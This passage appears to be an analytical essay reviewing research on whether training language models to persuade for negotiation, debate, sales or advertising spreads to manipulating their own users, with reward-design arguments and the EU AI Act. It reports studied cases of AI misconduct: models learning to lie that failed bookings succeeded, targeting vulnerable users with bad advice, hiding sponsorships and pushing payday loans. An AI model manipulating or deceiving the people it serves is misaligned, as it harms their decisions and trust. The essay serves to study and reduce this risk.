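# Does training AI to persuade for legitimate purposes lead it to manipulate its users?

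## What persuasion training is and what transfer would mean

Large language models learn to write by predicting text from a vast stock of existing writing, and are then trained further for particular jobs. Persuasion training is further training that makes a model better at changing what people believe or do. Most of it serves ordinary purposes. Companies and researchers have trained models to write one-sided arguments, debate, sell, haggle, raise money for charity and counsel people who want to stop smoking. Today's models are already very good at this kind of work. In one experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI systems shifted people's attitudes by 5.9 percentage points more than professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm did.

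The worry is that a model trained to persuade a judge or a buyer may later use that skill on a user, the person it should be helping.

### How models learn to persuade

Developers use two main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect example responses and adjust the model until it is more likely to produce similar text. The model learns how to persuade from the examples, and the training doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

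For health advice, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change*, fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 dialogues in the style of motivational interviewing, a form of counselling that draws out a person's own reasons for changing. They graded the counselling with a manual that gives credit for stressing the client's autonomy and counts persuasion without permission and confrontation as faults. The nearest example for essay writing is *Emergent Persuasion* (2025), in which Chang, Ho and colleagues took 1,294 short written arguments on 56 uncontroversial claims, removed the 280 that relied on deception, and fine-tuned a small model on the rest.

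Reinforcement learning works by trial and score. The model tries many responses, and training adjusts it towards those that score higher. Nobody has to show it how to get there. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer this way, with the reward

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

where B is the buyer's budget, C the seller's cost and P the price they agree on. Neither side knows the other's limit. With a budget of $50 and a cost of $30, a deal at $35 earns 15/20, or 0.75. A deal at $50 earns nothing, and so does walking away. Offering more than the budget, or breaking the required format, costs a full point.

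Before training, the model opened with offers close to its whole budget. It soon learned to open very low, and for a while its negotiations ended in deadlock. It then learned to back its low offers with persuasive talk, though it had no examples to copy. Its reward depended almost entirely on the outcome of the negotiation and had no term for honesty.

Other tasks need only a different score:

- **Debate.** Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had one model play both sides of an argument about a mathematics problem. One side proposes a solution, the other attacks it, and a weaker model votes eight times on whether the solution is right. If six votes go to the proposer, it earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The purpose is to help a weaker overseer catch a stronger model's mistakes.
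- **Fundraising.** Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026), in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, trained a system to ask simulated donors for gifts to Save the Children. At each turn it picks one of 27 strategies, among them logical appeals and praise for the listener. Its reward combines agreement to give and the size of the gift, minus a penalty when the donor backs out.
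- **Sales.** In *Learning to Sell* (2026), a seller agent earns the share of the list-price profit margin that it manages to keep.

Meta used the two methods one after the other in a single Facebook advertising product. It first fine-tuned a model to imitate curated advertisements. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the next step. Meta collected past advertisements that differed only in their wording, trained a second model to predict which wording drew more clicks, and used its predictions as the reward for training a new ad-writing model. In a ten-week trial with about 35,000 advertisers, the click-through rate was 6.7% higher with the model trained with this reward than with the imitator.

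In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) also found that choosing replies by their predicted effect worked better than imitating persuasive examples. They were trying to make open models more persuasive about politics. Fine-tuning on 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues from an earlier experiment brought no significant gain. Using a scoring model that predicted belief change to pick the best of at least twelve candidate replies at each turn added 2.3 percentage points. The researchers used the scoring model only to select replies, not for reinforcement learning. Other work does train directly on belief change. In *ToMAP* (2025), the persuader's reward is based on how much a listener model's agreement rises from one turn to the next.

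### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

The most useful definitions here come from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). Persuasion is any influence on a person's beliefs or actions that they could in principle resist, and it covers both rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's own decision-making. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes rational persuasion more simply as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation gets round their judgement by deceiving them, pressuring them or exploiting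 a weakness.

Whether a person ends up better or worse off does not show whether they were rationally persuaded or manipulated. El-Sayed and colleagues separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome. Sound arguments for a healthier diet can lead to an eating disorder, and manipulation bypasses a person's judgement even if they benefit from the result.

Suppose an adviser recommends a savings fund and mentions only its advantages, all of them real. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the ways to distort a choice, but they accept that any conversation has to select and arrange information. They object when the selection exploits a bias to hide the most relevant facts or distract from them. On that test, leaving out the fund's high fees is manipulative, but leaving out its dull brochure is not. It also matters whether the listener knows the speaker has a side. People discount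 an advertisement because they know it does, but they have no such reason to discount someone who appears neutral. Slant alone may therefore not be enough to make a message manipulative. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested a model's influence on people, and even its comparison group read information cards that favoured one side.

Suppose a doctor tells a heavy smoker that his children are afraid of losing him. The appeal works through fear and guilt, and both may be apt. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that good reasoning takes relevant emotions into account, and they contrast this with fearmongering, which exaggerates or invents dangers. That suggests a workable test of whether the danger is real and the feeling is in proportion to it. But they list guilt appeals as a manipulative strategy without considering whether the person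 has something to feel guilty about, which seems too quick.

El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice", since many conversations mix the two. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames the client about his body. Judging each of these cases requires knowing what the speaker left out, how large the danger really is and what the listener expects. This is a problem for training because a score that records only a sale or a changed mind includes none of that information.

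### Skill, disposition and transfer

A model's persuasive skill is how well it can change minds when it tries. Its disposition to persuade is how readily it tries, and by what methods, when nobody has told it to. A skilled model may rarely try to persuade unprompted, and an unskilled one may try often, so researchers measure persuasive success and persuasion attempts separately.

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) defines a persuasion attempt as any content whose apparent goal is to shape, reinforce or change someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not it succeeds. The researchers measure attempts because an argument that fails with one listener may work on another, and because no one can ethically test whether a chatbot can recruit real people into a terrorist group. Their test instructs the model to persuade, so it measures the model's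 willingness to follow that instruction. Chang and colleagues removed the instruction to see whether a model would start persuading on its own, which comes closer to measuring disposition as defined here.

The best evidence that manipulation and influence should be measured separately comes from a study by Akbulut and colleagues, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. In one condition, the researchers told Google's Gemini 3 Pro to pursue a hidden goal using manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the hidden goal without the tactics and told it not to deceive. They counted manipulative cues in the model's messages and measured changes in what people believed and did. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict the size of those changes. We therefore can't reliably infer how much a model influences people from how often it uses manipulative cues,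 or the reverse.

Transfer occurs when a skill or disposition that a model learned in training appears outside it. Some transfer of skill is easy to find. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a small model trained to persuade one listener model also became more persuasive with two others that were not used in its training. Liu and colleagues report that their buyer held up against stronger sellers than the one it had trained against. But in both cases someone had given the model the task of persuading the new listener. The skill could threaten users only if a disposition to persuade also transfers, or if something in the later situation, such as a goal or an instruction, prompts the model to use the skill.

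### A reward that never involves the user

Persuasion training rewards a model for persuading a judge, a seller, a donor or a reader of advertisements, but never for manipulating its user. The question is whether the model can still use that skill on its user.

To illustrate the format of a turn, Liu and colleagues show a buyer privately noting that its budget is $50, then telling the seller, "I can only do $35." Hagglers expect that sort of bluff. Suppose the same model later tells the person it was shopping for that the seller would go no lower than $45, when a better price was available. Training never rewarded statements like that, but it may or may not have made them more likely. The same is true of milder unendorsed influence, meaning influence that people did not ask for and would reject if they understood it.

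A better-documented failure, which is easy to confuse with this one, occurs when manipulating the user raises the model's reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The researchers built four settings: a therapy chatbot, a booking assistant whose booking tool returns an error, an adviser to people considering a harmful act such as trying cigarettes, and a chatbot for political questions.

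The model had already had safety training and at first behaved well almost everywhere. Within a few rounds it was learning to encourage drug use, to tell users that failed bookings had gone through, and to leave out the harm an action could do. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of users reward bad advice. The model learned to identify those users from cues in their background and gave them bad advice while treating everyone else properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly missed the change.

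Mixing in safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the training data. Filtering out conversations that a second model judged harmful stopped the booking assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking.

The users in these experiments were simulated, and Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic. They argue, however, that a small minority of real people who reward bad behaviour would be enough. The experiments show that this kind of reward can produce targeted manipulation, but they don't measure how often it does so in real products.

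Persuasion training differs from this case in where the score comes from. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, the model manipulated the same person who rated it, so a careful reader of the objective could have foreseen the danger. The objective in debate or negotiation training doesn't include the user, so no one can tell from it whether users are at risk. Williams and colleagues also found that harmful habits learned in one setting often appeared in the others, which is relevant to transfer, but training had rewarded those habits directly. A company may also put one model through both kinds of training, and then manipulation in the finished product would not by itself show which kind caused it.

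There are three main views on how persuasion training affects users. The first is that a model will use the skill on them too, because the same network that learned to persuade a judge or a buyer also answers their requests for help. The second is that a model can keep its roles separate, arguing hard when a task calls for it and being honest with the user. The third is that models gain the skill from general capability, whatever developers train them to do, so removing persuasion tasks would leave users about as exposed to manipulation as before.

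## Persuading for a user and persuading the user

All three views assume that persuading someone on a user's behalf is different from persuading the user. To tell which one a model is doing, we need to know who chose the goal, whose belief or action the model is trying to change (the target), and whom the model is supposed to help. One person can fill all three roles. The goal can also come from the operator, the business that deploys the model and writes its standing instructions.

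| Case | Who chose the goal | Target | Whom the model owes help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghostwritten op-ed | User | Readers | User |
| Negotiating with a stranger | User | Stranger | User |
| Reporting back on the talks | Nobody | User | User |
| Talking a user into exercise | User | User | User |
| A merchant's sales bot | Operator | User | Operator, and the user within limits |
| Shopping assistant with sponsored products | Operator | User | User, as far as the user can tell |
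| Assistant arguing for its own answer | Nobody | User | User |

### Seven cases

The op-ed is the easiest case. A user who asks for 700 words against a new parking charge wants a one-sided argument, and readers of an opinion page expect one. She also sees the draft before they do and can cut anything she wouldn't sign. But if the model makes up a statistic and she believes it, it has deceived both her and her readers.

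When an AI agent negotiates a purchase for a user, the seller loses what the user gains. The agent can keep the user's budget secret and open with a low offer, but it still owes the seller some honesty. If it invents a rival offer, it manipulates the seller, even though the user benefits. This wrongs the seller, but it doesn't show that the agent would also manipulate its user.

When the agent reports back, the user wants to know what the seller last offered and whether a better price was possible. Nobody has asked the agent to persuade her of anything. Suppose the seller won't go below $55 and the user's limit is $50. The agent can recommend paying the extra $5 and explain why. But if it falsely tells her that another buyer is about to take the item, it is using a trick on her that it might have used on the seller. This kind of transfer is hard to catch because she wasn't at the talks and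 may have only the agent's account of them.

A user who asks to be talked into exercising has chosen the goal and knows to expect persuasion. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, gives this kind of consent a lot of weight. One of its examples is a language-learning system that uses subliminal techniques, which influence people without their noticing. The Commission does not consider the system manipulative if it discloses the techniques and its users freely agree to them. But agreeing to a goal doesn't mean agreeing to every method. Someone who wants a firm push on Monday morning hasn't agreed to be told that one missed run will damage her heart. If she says on Thursday that she has had enough, she is resisting a goal she set herself, and her latest clear refusal should normally take priority.

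A furniture shop that puts a sales chatbot on its website wants it to persuade users to buy. People accept this from human salespeople because they know the shop pays them. The chatbot works for the shop, as trained sales agents do, but it still owes customers truthful answers about the furniture.

A shopping assistant with sponsored products can have the same operator, goal and target as the sales bot, but the user thinks she is getting neutral advice.

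An assistant that argues for its own answer has no sponsor and no instructions to persuade. If a user misreads a contract and the assistant explains the mistake, it is helping. The assistant's behavior is harder to judge if it keeps returning to the point after the user disagrees, or leaves out the best objection to its own reading.

### A short test

Three questions sort most of these cases:

- Who set the goal?
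- Does the target know that someone is trying to persuade them?
- Would the target accept the method if they saw it?

When the user set the goal and someone else is the target, the model is persuading for the user, and the questions about knowledge and method are about fairness to an outsider. Those two questions matter much more when the user is the target. The sales bot passes if customers know what it is and it makes only fair, true claims. The agent that invents a second buyer fails all three tests, because its user never set that goal, doesn't know about it and would object if she saw how it worked. An assistant that hides its sponsors fails on knowledge, however good the products are.

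### Experiments on sponsored recommendations

Advertising has made sponsored assistants a practical problem. Google put advertisements into its AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in January 2026. Researchers have since studied what happens when an operator asks the model itself to favour a sponsor.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models act as flight-booking assistants. The operator's instructions encouraged the models to prioritise certain airlines but let them decide. Each model could recommend a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users whose messages suggested they were well off and 49%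 of those who seemed poorer.

In another test, the user asked to book with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up the sponsored flight anyway, and most did so often. When they did, they didn't disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and hid the price 21% of the time. The researchers found no false statements about cost, duration or stopovers, so a check for lies alone would have missed this behavior.

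Wu and colleagues also told the models to act only in the customer's interest. Many then recommended the sponsored flight less often, though few stopped completely. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini instead recommended it more often, in many cases more than 90% of the time.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the tests on ten models that anyone can download and two older OpenAI models. The downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials, but in only 1.0% when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. The same request reduced the OpenAI models' rate from 53% to zero. So these models could serve users well, but users had to know to ask for the table.

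A table of prices is less likely to help someone if the assistant is steering them towards a harmful product. In one test, the operator told the assistant to promote payday lenders, and the user described money troubles. The two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the others did so in 95.8%. Maier and colleagues counted promotions by searching for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan". This would also count warnings against payday lenders, but a check of 30 replies suggested that it inflated the figure by less than two percent.

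Small choices in measurement can change such results greatly. In an early run, the model that graded the replies also had access to the assistant's private reasoning. It counted the word "sponsoring" there as disclosure to the user, so the measured rate of concealment was 3%. After the researchers corrected this, the rate was about 70%.

The users in both studies were scripted. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran the best experiments so far on real people. They asked 2,012 American ebook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, and randomly marked a fifth of them as sponsored. Some participants used a search page, and the rest talked to one of five leading models.

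| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

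Accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference, but telling the chatbot to persuade made a large difference. The five models did not differ significantly.

The models rarely made things up. Participants were most likely to pick a sponsored book when the model attached caveats to the alternatives or described them briefly and flatly. The models chose these tactics themselves, so the link may not be causal. But it fits the distinction El-Sayed and colleagues draw between selecting information and selecting it to distort a choice, since a comparison can be unfair even if each description is accurate.

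These experiments show that models will often follow an operator's instructions at the user's expense, and that a line in those instructions can be enough to make a model use its persuasive skill against its user. They don't show that persuasion training caused this, because none of them compared the same model with and without that training.

### Where the test gives no clear answer

Knowing that someone is trying to persuade you may not help you discount what they say. Salvi and colleagues warned one group and labelled the sponsored books, but the share who chose one fell by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that people noticed the label but didn't take it into account when weighing the chatbot's arguments. Checking whether users know about the persuasion may therefore not show whether they are protected from it.

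It is even harder to establish whether the target would accept the method. Salvi and colleagues came close to testing this. After the task, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let participants choose again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that the chatbot had tried to persuade. It fell by 1.2 points in the search group, which was not statistically significant.

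Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had created genuine conviction, since most people who had kept their book went on keeping it. That seems generous, because roughly two thirds of participants in every group had preferred a dollar to the book before they learned about the sponsorship, so few were very attached to the book they had picked. The 5-point fall in the share keeping the book also amounts to about one in seven of those who had kept it.

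On the other hand, the persuaded groups didn't value their books measurably less than the others did. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) similarly notes that choosing a sponsored product doesn't necessarily leave someone worse off. But the choice between book and cash was only about the book, and a person can be happy with a novel and still resent how the chatbot sold it to them.

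It also matters when people are asked whether they approve of the persuasion. Successful persuasion changes what people want, so their approval afterwards may be partly a result of the persuasion itself. Using the answer they would have given beforehand avoids this problem, but it would also count against a good argument that changed someone's mind about how they like to be argued with. In the exercise case, the answers before and after can differ within a week.

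Asking who set the goal doesn't help when nobody did, as when an assistant argues for its own answer. The nearest evidence comes from Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*. They told 407 people about a fictional city that was planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and participants decided whether to approve it. Participants then talked to an assistant that gave prewritten counterarguments but was instructed not to recommend a decision or openly disagree with the experts.

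Most participants who first approved the budget later rejected it. The researchers varied the assistant's warmth and whether it tailored explanations to the participant's background, and the plain version shifted people's confidence in the experts the most. By design, neither side had the correct answer, so participants weren't giving up a right answer for a wrong one.

The study shows how readily people may defer to an assistant on an unfamiliar subject, even when it isn't flattering them. It is weaker evidence about models that argue unprompted, because the researchers told this one what to argue. Every participant also had an assistant that opposed the experts, so some of the change may come from being prompted to reconsider. For an assistant's own answers, checking whether it gives the reasons against its view and stops arguing once the user has decided is more useful than asking who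 set the goal.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

European law does not depend on who set the goal or whom the model was meant to help. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act covers certain techniques used "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people, so it can protect the stranger in a negotiation as well as the user. The European Commission breaks the prohibition into four conditions, and all of them must hold:

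1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. Those techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

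The words "or the effect" matter for persuasion training because its objective may never involve users. Chang and colleagues cite them as a reason to study persuasion that nobody prompted. The Commission also reads "purposefully" to cover more than intentional manipulation. It says the prohibition can apply when a system picks up manipulative techniques from its training data, or learns to deceive because deception improves its performance on a task, even if the developer didn't mean this to happen. This closely resembles the feared side effect of persuasion training. The Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulation, as long as the provider has taken suitable precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely.

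One of the Commission's examples is a well-being chatbot meant to support a healthy lifestyle. The prohibition applies if the chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities and gets some of them to exercise without rest or water, when this could be expected to give them heart attacks. It applies even though the provider never intended this.

Article 5 permits some influence that bypasses a person's judgement, because its ban requires significant harm. Steering someone towards a sponsored novel would almost certainly not meet that requirement. The Commission says the ban also does not cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because any discomfort is temporary and the benefit is large.

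Promoting payday loans to someone in financial trouble is a stronger candidate for prohibition. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This ban, too, applies whether materially distorting behavior is the system's objective or only its effect, and it also requires that significant harm be at least reasonably likely. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive may be more relevant to most sponsored recommendations. It has no threshold of significant harm, and even accurate information can be misleading under the directive if the seller presents it in a way that distorts the buyer's decision. Neither law treats advertising as manipulative in itself.

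Breaking Article 5 can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them apply only from 2 August 2026. Most member states consulted for the report, published in May, saw no need to change the list of banned practices, but also said they had too little practical experience to judge how well it worked.

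## The case that persuasion training will reach users

The argument that persuasion training puts users at risk has four premises:

1. Training a model to persuade raises a general skill, which the model can use outside the task it trained on.
2. That skill works on users as well as on judges, buyers and donors.
3. Something in ordinary conversations can prompt the model to use it.
4. Nothing in the training objective opposes this.

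If all four premises hold, we should expect that a model trained to persuade other people will also try to persuade its users, at least some of the time. This could happen without anyone intending it and without the model having a plan of its own. The evidence is thinner for the last two premises, which are about disposition, than for the first two, which are about skill.

### Barnes's essay and two recent versions

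Beth Barnes's essay *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) stated this worry early. Barnes, who later founded the AI evaluation group METR, called persuasion a "natural, profitable, easy-to-train-for" use of machine learning. Her main reason was that feedback is cheap. A developer can pay people $20 an hour to chat with a model for ten minutes and then ask what they believe, so $100 million buys 30 million conversations. Training a model to explain things correctly is harder, because experts have to check the explanations. She saw this difference in difficulty as a special case of the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to do what people actually want.

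Barnes was thinking mostly of models that learn from the people they talk to. She expected naive use of customer feedback to produce assistants that tell people what they want to hear, which is closer to the failure Williams and colleagues later demonstrated than to transfer. But she also described a scenario that matters for transfer, in which an assistant is reliable on everything its users can check, so they come to trust it on things they can't.

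She also had doubts, because evolution should have made people hard to manipulate and short attempts at political persuasion seemed to have small effects. She gave a 30% chance that such an assistant would be possible at least a year before AI capable of long-term strategic planning, and called her numbers "very made-up". She guessed that the whole threat was about a tenth as large as the threat from more standard alignment failures. Her doubt about short attempts at persuasion looks weaker now that AI systems are more persuasive by text than professional canvassers.

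Two recent papers are more directly about side effects. Chang and colleagues note that earlier research mostly studied misuse, where someone tells a model to persuade. They worry that developers who train a model for a harmless purpose, such as suggesting purchases or acting as a companion, could end up with one that also pushes people towards harmful beliefs.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* that developers now train leading models to negotiate and run companies, which requires persuasion. They expect this kind of training to make fabrication, coercion and similar methods much more common without direct intervention.

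### Does the skill carry over to users?

A good negotiator works out why the other side is hesitating, frames the offer to answer that worry, and waits for the right moment to ask for a decision. The same skills work on the negotiator's own client.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a small model to persuade simulated listeners. Each listener had a hidden reason for resisting a proposal: a firm belief, a threat to their identity, a dislike of being pushed, or mixed feelings. The persuader saw only the conversation, so it had to infer this reason. After each reply, the researchers privately asked the listener model three yes-or-no questions, including whether the persuader understood its real concern. The persuader earned reward when the answers became more favourable, and also for the listener's final decision.

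The trained model won full agreement in 52.5% of new scenarios, compared with 25.8% for the best of five models without this training. It also did well with listener models it hadn't trained against. The scenarios covered health, money, work, education and relationships, all subjects people bring to chatbots. Users may even be easier to persuade than these listeners, because they have asked for help and have less reason to be on guard.

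One objection is that persuasion depends too much on the listener to be a single general skill. In *A Thousand Faces* (2026), one persuader model took part in 27,000 dialogues on 200 topics. Using the same method, it succeeded 33% to 62% of the time with one listener model, depending on the subject area, and never more than 12% with another. The researchers also changed the model that judged success, which may explain part of the gap. *PersuaRL* (2026) describes a system trained to sell motor insurance and then tested on negotiation, and its developers say they do not claim that persuasion generalises universally.

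A general persuasive skill can work better on some listeners than on others. The argument assumes only that training on one task makes a model somewhat more persuasive on others. Researchers could test this by training a model to haggle over prices and then measuring whether it has become better at, say, persuading people to exercise.

A stronger objection is that much of this training uses simulated listeners, which may not respond as people do. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, took replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their mind. Eight models played the original poster and judged whether each reply would have changed the poster's view. Their agreement with the real posters was between 0.08 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People were more open to replies that brought in new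 material, while the models favored replies that stayed close to the original post and gave too little weight to emotional appeals. A model trained to persuade such listeners may learn tricks that work only on other models.

I would expect this to limit the transfer of skill to users, though not to prevent it.

Greater length and links were the strongest signs of a convincing reply for both people and models. Each score also rests on one poster's reaction, which another person might have struggled to predict too. Some training uses real behaviour, such as the clicks on advertisements that Meta used. An experiment could settle the question by measuring how far real users change their minds when they talk to the same model before and after persuasion training.

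### What could prompt it?

Disagreement may prompt a model to try to persuade its user. In Chang and colleagues' test, the simulated user opens by rejecting a claim, and persuasion training made their model argue for the claim more often on most kinds of topic. A goal left over from an earlier task may have the same effect. An agent that has just spent twenty messages pushing a seller's price down may still have that exchange in its context when it reports back to its user. An operator's instructions can also prompt a model to persuade its user, as the experiments on sponsored flights and books showed.

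Models may try to persuade users without being prompted to. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) had five models answer simulated users who wanted information or advice. Of the models' 7,657 replies, 7,654 contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63.4% of human replies to the same questions, collected from Reddit.

That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the most common technique by far was logical appeal, and an adviser should usually give people reasons. When told to be persuasive, the models used framing more often than they did when answering ordinary questions, by 18.4 percentage points, and invitations to reflect fell by 17.6 points, to 3.7% of replies.

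This difference suggests a test. If persuasion training reaches users, a trained model's ordinary advice should move towards the instructed style, with more framing and fewer invitations to think things over. Researchers would need to repeat the test with varied training data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of bad examples produces broad bad behaviour, was highly sensitive to seemingly minor features of the data.

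### Two policies with the same score

A policy is a model's way of choosing what to say in each situation. Suppose two policies score equally well at persuading third parties, but one tells its user candidly how a negotiation went, while the other tells her whatever will get her to accept the deal. If training measures only the negotiation, it won't favor either policy.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes the general problem that the same training process can produce many models that score equally well in testing but behave very differently in use. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that a model can also keep its skills in a new setting but stop pursuing the goal it was trained on. An agent that had learned to get through the levels of a video game and collect a coin could still get through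 changed levels, but it no longer pursued the coin.

When the training objective rewards a candid policy and a manipulative one equally, which one the model learns depends on the starting model, its other training and chance. Training for honesty favours the candid policy, while training on user ratings may favour the manipulative one. Chance can matter a good deal, at least in small models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that, in the most extreme case, repeating the same fine-tuning with a different random seed moved a model's harmfulness score from 0.73 to 0.82. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), models that differed only in the random seed of their original training ranged in accuracy from 0.30 to 0.54 on a new kind of question after the same fine-tuning.

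Now suppose the developer adds user conversations to the training and subtracts 0.5 whenever a grader catches the model manipulating its user.

| What training measures | Candid policy | Manipulative policy |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party persuasion only | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| User conversations added, with no penalty | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Penalty of 0.5, grader catches every case | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Penalty of 0.5, grader catches one case in five | 0.8 | 0.7 |
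| As above, but manipulation also earns 0.15 in user ratings | 0.8 | 0.85 |

The penalty breaks the tie, even with a poor grader. But it fails if manipulation raises the reward by more than the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. In the last row, the expected penalty is 0.1 and the gain is 0.15, so training favours the manipulative policy.

### Zero reward is different from a penalty

A common form of reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a model answers a user four times, and one answer is manipulative. If all four score zero, they all equal the average, so training neither reinforces nor discourages any of them. If the manipulative answer scores −0.5, the average is −0.125. The candid answers are 0.125 above average and the manipulative one is 0.375 below, so training makes candid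 answers more likely.

Training can discourage a behaviour that scores zero if the alternatives score higher. The negotiating buyer scored zero for walking away and more for a good deal, so training encouraged it to stay in the negotiation.

Even when scores in user conversations are equal, the model's behaviour there can also change, because a change that improves its haggling may alter how it talks to users. Training can't correct this without a penalty, and a penalty can only correct manipulation that the model sometimes tries during training.

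Wei and colleagues tested a penalty in a game where a model plays a prosecutor trying to convince a juror. They write that a reward based only on the outcome "does not distinguish" acceptable methods from misaligned ones, so they subtracted 0.3 for each bad strategy the prosecutor used from a list of eleven. A stubborn juror starts out 10% convinced, so the prosecutor can gain at most 0.9, and three bad strategies would cancel all of it. The game has no user, so the penalty protects only the juror.

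The reward used by Liu, Shen and colleagues included no question about whether the listener felt pressured. Their simulated listeners resisted obvious pressure, so the persuader lost reward for clumsy pushing but not for pressure that worked.

### Would a candid model stay candid?

The main objection to the last premise is that training starts from a model with existing habits, which reinforcement learning tends to preserve. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that when many policies solve a new task equally well, reinforcement learning tends to settle on one close to the starting model. It learns from the model's own attempts, so it mostly makes some existing responses more likely and others less. In a toy experiment, a network had to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, and could answer with any digit of the correct parity. Reinforcement learning damaged the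 network's earlier abilities less than supervised fine-tuning on arbitrarily chosen correct answers did.

If a model starts out candid and candour doesn't make it worse at the persuasion task, training's tendency to keep a model close to its original behaviour should help it stay candid. Many developers strengthen this tendency by adding an explicit penalty for drifting from the original model, as Liu, Shen and colleagues did.

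However, the protection is weaker if deception raises the task score, because the honest and deceptive policies then no longer score equally. Wei and colleagues found that outcome-only training greatly increased fabrication. Supervised fine-tuning, the method Chang and colleagues used, can also move a model much further from its starting point. Shenfeld and colleagues measured whether models kept their general knowledge and skills, not whether they stayed honest when they could gain by misleading a user.

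To test this directly, researchers could measure how candid a model is with users, then train several copies of it, using different random seeds, only to persuade third parties. They would train other copies for equally long on a task without persuasion. If the persuasion-trained copies then misled users more often than the others, the objection would fail. If both groups stayed as candid as the original, the starting model's habits would be enough to keep it candid with users, at least for that kind of training.

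## The case that a model can keep its roles apart

On this view, persuasion training teaches a model when to persuade rather than giving it a general habit of persuading. The model learns to argue one side when asked to, to haggle when its task is to negotiate, and to answer plainly when a user wants to know something.

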